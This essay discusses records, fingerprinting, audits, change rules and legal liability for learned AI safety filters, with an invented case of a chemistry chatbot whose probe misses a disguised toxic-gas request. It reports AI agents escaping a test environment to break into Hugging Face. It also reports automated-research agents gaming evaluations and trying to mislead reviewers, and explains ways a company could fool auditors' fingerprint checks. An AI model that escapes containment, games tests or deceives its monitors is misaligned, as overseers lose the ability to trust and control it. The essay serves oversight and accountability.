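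The rule for missed regulatory deadlines should differ as well. Treating a regulator's silence as approval protects insurers from slow officials, and it would suit an urgent repair. But if a new chatbot's only defence against weapons requests is an untested filter, the company should have to wait for the regulator's decision.

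## Records, changes and responsibility for a learned control

Approval of a learned control covers one set of weights, attached to one model, at one threshold. If the control fails months later, somebody has to find out whether the company was still using the approved weights, who changed them if not, and who is responsible for the harm. Nobody can work this out from the weights, so the company has to keep records as it goes along.

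### What to keep

| Record | What someone can find out from it later |
|---|---|
| Written policy, with dates | Whether the control broke the rules or the rules allowed the answer |
| Training examples, labels and labelling guidelines | Who judged the borderline cases, and on what instructions |
| Optimizer settings and code | Whether training again gives a similar control |
| Rejected candidates and their scores | How wide the search was, and whether a safer candidate lost |
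| Threshold, with every change | Which policy was in force on a given day |
| Test results for that exact version | What the approver knew |
| Name of the approver | Who accepted the error rates |
| Fingerprint of the whole package | Whether the deployed control is the approved one |

Training a control again from these records seldom reproduces it exactly. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. The company therefore needs to keep the finished control as well as the records. A probe with 188,416 weights takes up less than a megabyte. The chatbot that supplies its activations is far larger, so a company may want to delete old versions, but then nobody can rerun a disputed exchange. Storing the activations instead would take about 377 megabytes per 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per number.

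*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, grades an audit's evidence by the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If an independent laboratory tested a filter carefully but nobody knew who had labelled the test messages, the whole test would get the labels' lower grade. This rule seems right, since bad labels would make both error rates wrong.

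### How a fingerprint works

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method it has 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody is publicly known to have found two files that share one. An overseer could use it like this:

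1. At approval, the auditor puts the probe's weights, the threshold, the averaging rule and the fingerprint of the chatbot's own weights into one package.
2. The auditor computes the package's fingerprint and writes it into the signed approval.
3. Whenever the service starts, the computer that loads the package computes the fingerprint again, and stops if it differs.
4. The auditor repeats the check without warning.

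The package has to be complete. If the auditor fingerprinted only the weights, somebody could raise the two-input classifier's threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, so that it blocked nothing, without changing the fingerprint. A company that wants to publish a fingerprint without revealing its threshold also needs to add a long secret random number to the file. Otherwise, anyone could compute the fingerprints of 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matched.

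Fingerprints can protect the records too. If each new entry in a log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. An auditor who holds only the latest fingerprint can then tell if someone has changed an earlier entry, but not if an entry was false from the start.

The third step is the weak point because the company owns the computer, and its software could report the approved fingerprint while running something else. An auditor can send the same messages to an approved copy and to the live service and compare the scores, but a dishonest company might recognize the test messages. Companies also change their systems without intending to deceive anyone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarization.

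Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used 1,500 small classifiers to simulate a developer who deceives an auditor by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this substitution, and the early layers helped most. An auditor who worries about substitution therefore has a reason to ask for activations as well as outputs, although the classifiers in the study were much smaller than a commercial filter.

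### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company would first commit to its weights with something like a fingerprint. It could then prove, for any exchange, that those weights produced the reported verdict without showing them to the auditor.

Proving a model's run takes a lot of computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving a million exchanges a day would keep more than 10,000 machines busy around the clock, though newer methods may be faster.

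Proving a random sample is more realistic. If the company used an unapproved control on 1 per cent of exchanges, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the proofs would take about 75 machine-hours. The company would have to commit to all its verdicts before the auditor drew the sample, because otherwise it could rerun the chosen exchanges with the approved control.

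A linear probe's weighted sum takes little arithmetic, so it is relatively easy to prove, but the proof starts from activations that the company could have invented. Showing that they came from the real conversation requires proving the chatbot's computation as well, which takes far more computation. Even then, the proof would establish only that the company used the approved weights, not that those weights were good.

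### When the model underneath changes

A probe or steering vector applies to specific positions in one model's activations. Suppose a probe has weights of 1.2 and −0.7 and a constant of −0.4, and uses a logistic function to turn the weighted sum into a score. A harmful message that produces the activations 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.62. If the company then installs a model that writes exactly the same answers but stores the two activations in the opposite order, the probe receives 0.1 and 0.8, and the score falls to 0.30. The control has stopped working, although the probe's file hasn't changed and users see the same chatbot.

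A lightly retrained model may have nearly the same activations as before, so a probe trained on the old model sometimes still works after an update, but only a test on the new model can show whether it does. Prompts can also stop working after an update, though the problem is milder.

The strictest rule would require full re-approval after every change. This suits the replacement of a whole model, because old test results are weak evidence about the new one, but it is too slow for urgent repairs. Re-approval can also be too slow for changes to insurance rates.

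Another rule would require review only when a change passes some limit. The limit should apply to individual verdicts, since a small change in weights can have large effects, and the overall error rate can stay the same when verdicts change. If an old filter and its replacement each miss 5 of the same 100 harmful messages, they may miss entirely different ones. Ten verdicts would then have changed, and five messages that used to be blocked would get through, while the missed-attack rate stayed at 5 per cent. Small changes also add up. If each update may raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points without review, ten updates can take it from 1 to 3 per cent, unless the company compares each version with the last one approved.

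The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers propose a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Similarly, the EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a high-risk system that continues to learn in use changes in ways the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

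A plan for a weapons filter might let the company retrain it on new attacks under the same written policy. The new version would have to block those attacks, keep the upper bound on missed attacks below 1 per cent on fresh messages, and keep false refusals below 0.15 per cent in each approved language. A new chatbot, a new language or a higher threshold would fall outside the plan. Such a plan can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, but it seems the best arrangement for repairs, provided that somebody checks afterwards that the company followed it.

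### What outside auditors get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Cost | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and scores, with safety classifiers on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
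| 2 | Some internals, parts of the training data, all safety measures, and staff in interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in systems outside the sample |
| 3 | All internals and training data, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | The same, with hardware checks and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

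Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of auditing for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An auditor at the first level could measure how much a classifier blocks but couldn't inspect its labels. At the second, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the deployed model matches the audited one. From the third level on, a certificate would lapse automatically after a material change, although they concede that the field hasn't agreed on what counts as material. They thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027, and the fourth late that year, if large investments began soon.

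An auditor's independence depends on money as well as access. Under the proposal, a lead auditor would hold no shares in the company, and the auditor's payment would not depend on the findings. An auditor who hopes for repeat business may still soften a report, so at the third level someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

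*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) argues that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility, and that internal audit easily becomes "safety-washing". Brundage and colleagues also consider internal audit insufficient, and want a nonprofit body, with government approval of its standards, to oversee the auditors. Their own project has ties to business. Brundage's institute, AVERI, receives funding from the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). Two of the Brundage paper's authors work there, and the paper urges governments to clarify insurance coverage for AI risks. The paper lists the affiliations, and they don't make its advice wrong, but auditors should disclose ties of this kind.

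A more practical difficulty is that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes this and adds that researchers who probe models without permission risk legal threats. Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents on a cybersecurity test escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

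Short visits by outside evaluators can still find flaws. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this visit and another, and argues for a permanent presence instead. Evaluators would have access like an employee's and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but that audit covers compliance with the law, and a company with a poor filter can still comply.

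Goyal and colleagues also simulated auditors who estimated how differently a model treats two groups. More queries and more computing helped these auditors more than seeing the model's internals did. An auditor who suspects that a filter refuses Swahili speakers too often may therefore do better to ask for 10,000 extra test queries than for the weights.

### Seven decisions behind one failure

Suppose a tutoring company sells a chemistry chatbot under its own brand and buys the safety probe from a vendor. A user disguises a request for a toxic gas as a question about cleaning products. The probe gives the exchange a score of 0.58, the threshold is 0.60, and the chatbot answers. The user releases the gas and injures two neighbours. Investigators then rerun the exchange from the records:

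| Who | What they controlled | What the records show | Would another decision have blocked the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy author | The wording of the rules | The policy bans toxic gases but doesn't mention household products | Possibly, through the labels |
| Data labeller | Labels on the examples | Marked 40 similar questions harmless, as the guidelines allowed | Yes. With new labels and retraining, the score is 0.66 |
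| Engineer | Training and tests | Reported low scores on cleaning questions | Unclear. The engineer had no power to delay the sale |
| Threshold setter | The threshold | Raised it from 0.50 to 0.60 after complaints about refusals | Yes |
| Approver | Permission to deploy | Approved the probe at 0.50 and never saw the change | Only by insisting on control over later changes |
| Vendor | What it sold and what it told buyers | Left the engineer's warning out of the manual | Perhaps, if the warning had kept the threshold at 0.50 |
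| Deployer | Whether to offer the service, and in what form | Replaced the chatbot's model without retesting the probe | Not by keeping the old model, where the score is 0.57 |

Either the old threshold or better labels would have prevented the harm, so both decisions caused it, and there is no correct way to assign each a percentage of the harm. Causing the harm also doesn't settle who deserves blame. The labeller followed the guidelines, but the vendor's silence is hard to excuse, even though its effect is uncertain. The tutoring company also broke a sensible rule by swapping the model without a test, which made no difference here but might the next time it swaps models.

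The comparison depends on the quality of the records. Without the threshold's history, the investigators would see only that the probe scored a dangerous request slightly too low, and they would probably blame the engineer. The retrained probe's score is also less certain than the others because another training run might give a different number, so the investigators should repeat the retraining several times.

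### What European law adds

The AI Act's main rules on documentation, logs and human oversight cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Article 14 requires the people overseeing such a system to be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, but doesn't specify how well. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

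A weapons filter on a general chatbot would rarely count as high-risk, but the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. The European Commission report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (DG CNECT, 2026) explains that the code divides responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever holds one of these responsibilities must also be given the staff, money, information and computing power to carry it out. In the invented case, a risk owner with those resources would have been the obvious person to approve the higher threshold.

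The injured neighbours would rely on a different law, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless. But according to the legal publisher Chambers, they must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

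The directive's rules on disclosure and proof matter for opaque controls. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

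This gives companies a reason to keep records that help them, but it may also discourage them from creating records that could hurt them, since a company can't disclose a document it never created. Requiring companies to keep specific records would remove that choice. Claimants can sue for ten years after the product goes on the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, so records kept for only a year would be of little use.

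The tutoring company would count as the manufacturer because it put its brand on the chatbot. The vendor could also be liable for making a defective component, though it might blame the threshold its customer chose. Missing one dangerous message doesn't make a filter defective, since every filter misses some. The neighbours' best argument would be that the company weakened the filter without testing it. The user's crime wouldn't reduce the company's liability if the defect also helped cause the harm. A court might have to decide whether dangerous instructions are a defect in software or just information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

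The directive covers harm to people but not lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), which also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive also doesn't cover a product that never went on the market, such as a model that escapes during testing. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made other claims easier. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents with AI agents, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over it in October.

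### California's law and its suit against OpenAI

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law defines those incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. A filter failure that injured two people would probably not qualify either, since the law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

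California used older and broader laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it trained and tested models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state still has to prove these allegations.

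The suit is also partly about records. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

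California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count very differently. The orders could matter much more than the penalties. The case concerns isolation and monitoring rather than a particular learned filter, but the same reasoning would apply to one. If the state wins, a company that describes its safeguards as robust will need evidence that they were, and it will have a weak defence in arguing that one agent's action was unpredictable if it could foresee that kind of failure.

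### Controls designed by AI agents

In the invented case, people made all seven decisions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents make several of them. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. This changed the model's own weights rather than adding a separate filter. For jailbreaks, the agents combined extra training with edits to the refusal direction.

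On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a test that the agents never saw. The unseen test matters because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods.

The experiment kept unusually strict records. Before seeing any results, an agent had to describe its method, and the system froze the description so that the agent couldn't adjust its reasons afterwards. One monitor checked the code against the rules, and another compared it with the description. Approval applied only to the exact code they had checked, so any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator would not score a method without one. Human developers could adopt the same procedure.

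A later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 methods among their results. But the monitors ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots. The researchers also say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

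*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents can produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues reduced that risk by choosing failures with established tests. When a failure is new, agents have no comparable test to work towards and supervisors have nothing to check the results against.

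Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directs work done with AI and accepts the result is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, the company would pause the work and any release that depends on it. They must know the design and the process thoroughly, but don't have to explain the model's internals better than the field can. This is a sensible standard for a learned control, because a developer should be able to say why the agent's training examples were suitable and how many methods the agent tried, even if nobody can say what one weight means. Bodkin and colleagues haven't yet shown that people who pass such an interview catch more errors.

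### Whether opacity dissolves responsibility

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible only for what they can control and predict. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so he concluded that there may be no one we can fairly blame for what it does. The seven decisions seem to support him, because nobody in the story wanted the chatbot to answer and most of them could blame somebody else.

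But a company can predict roughly how many errors a control will make without predicting any particular one. In the invented validation file for a weapons filter, the company couldn't know which dangerous request would get through next, but it knew to expect about one every two days and chose to run the service anyway. It didn't need to understand the filter's weights to make that choice. California has applied a similar idea to civil claims since January 2026. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

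Matthias's argument is stronger when an attack is new and nobody knew the error rate. Even then, the company controls how hard it looks for attacks, how fast it can shut the service down, and whether it offers the service at all. Amer and colleagues prove that some policies allow no perfect guard, but they argue that people remain responsible whether perfection is promised or impossible. They want accountable people to have the information, time and authority to challenge or suspend a system.

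Making the deployer answer for everything also has drawbacks. A small tutoring company can't inspect a probe whose weights the vendor keeps secret. Within a company, responsibility may also fall on whoever signed the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The approver in the invented case, who never saw the new threshold, would be easy to blame in this way.

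It helps to separate compensation from blame. The neighbours shouldn't have to work out which of seven people made the decisive mistake, so the company that offered the chatbot should pay them first. It can then recover money from the vendor if the records show that the vendor hid a known weakness. Blame should depend on what each person knew and could change. Before buying the probe, a deployer can require the vendor to provide test results, disclose known weaknesses and give notice of every change. If the vendor refuses and the deployer buys the probe anyway, the deployer has chosen to take the risk of not having that information.
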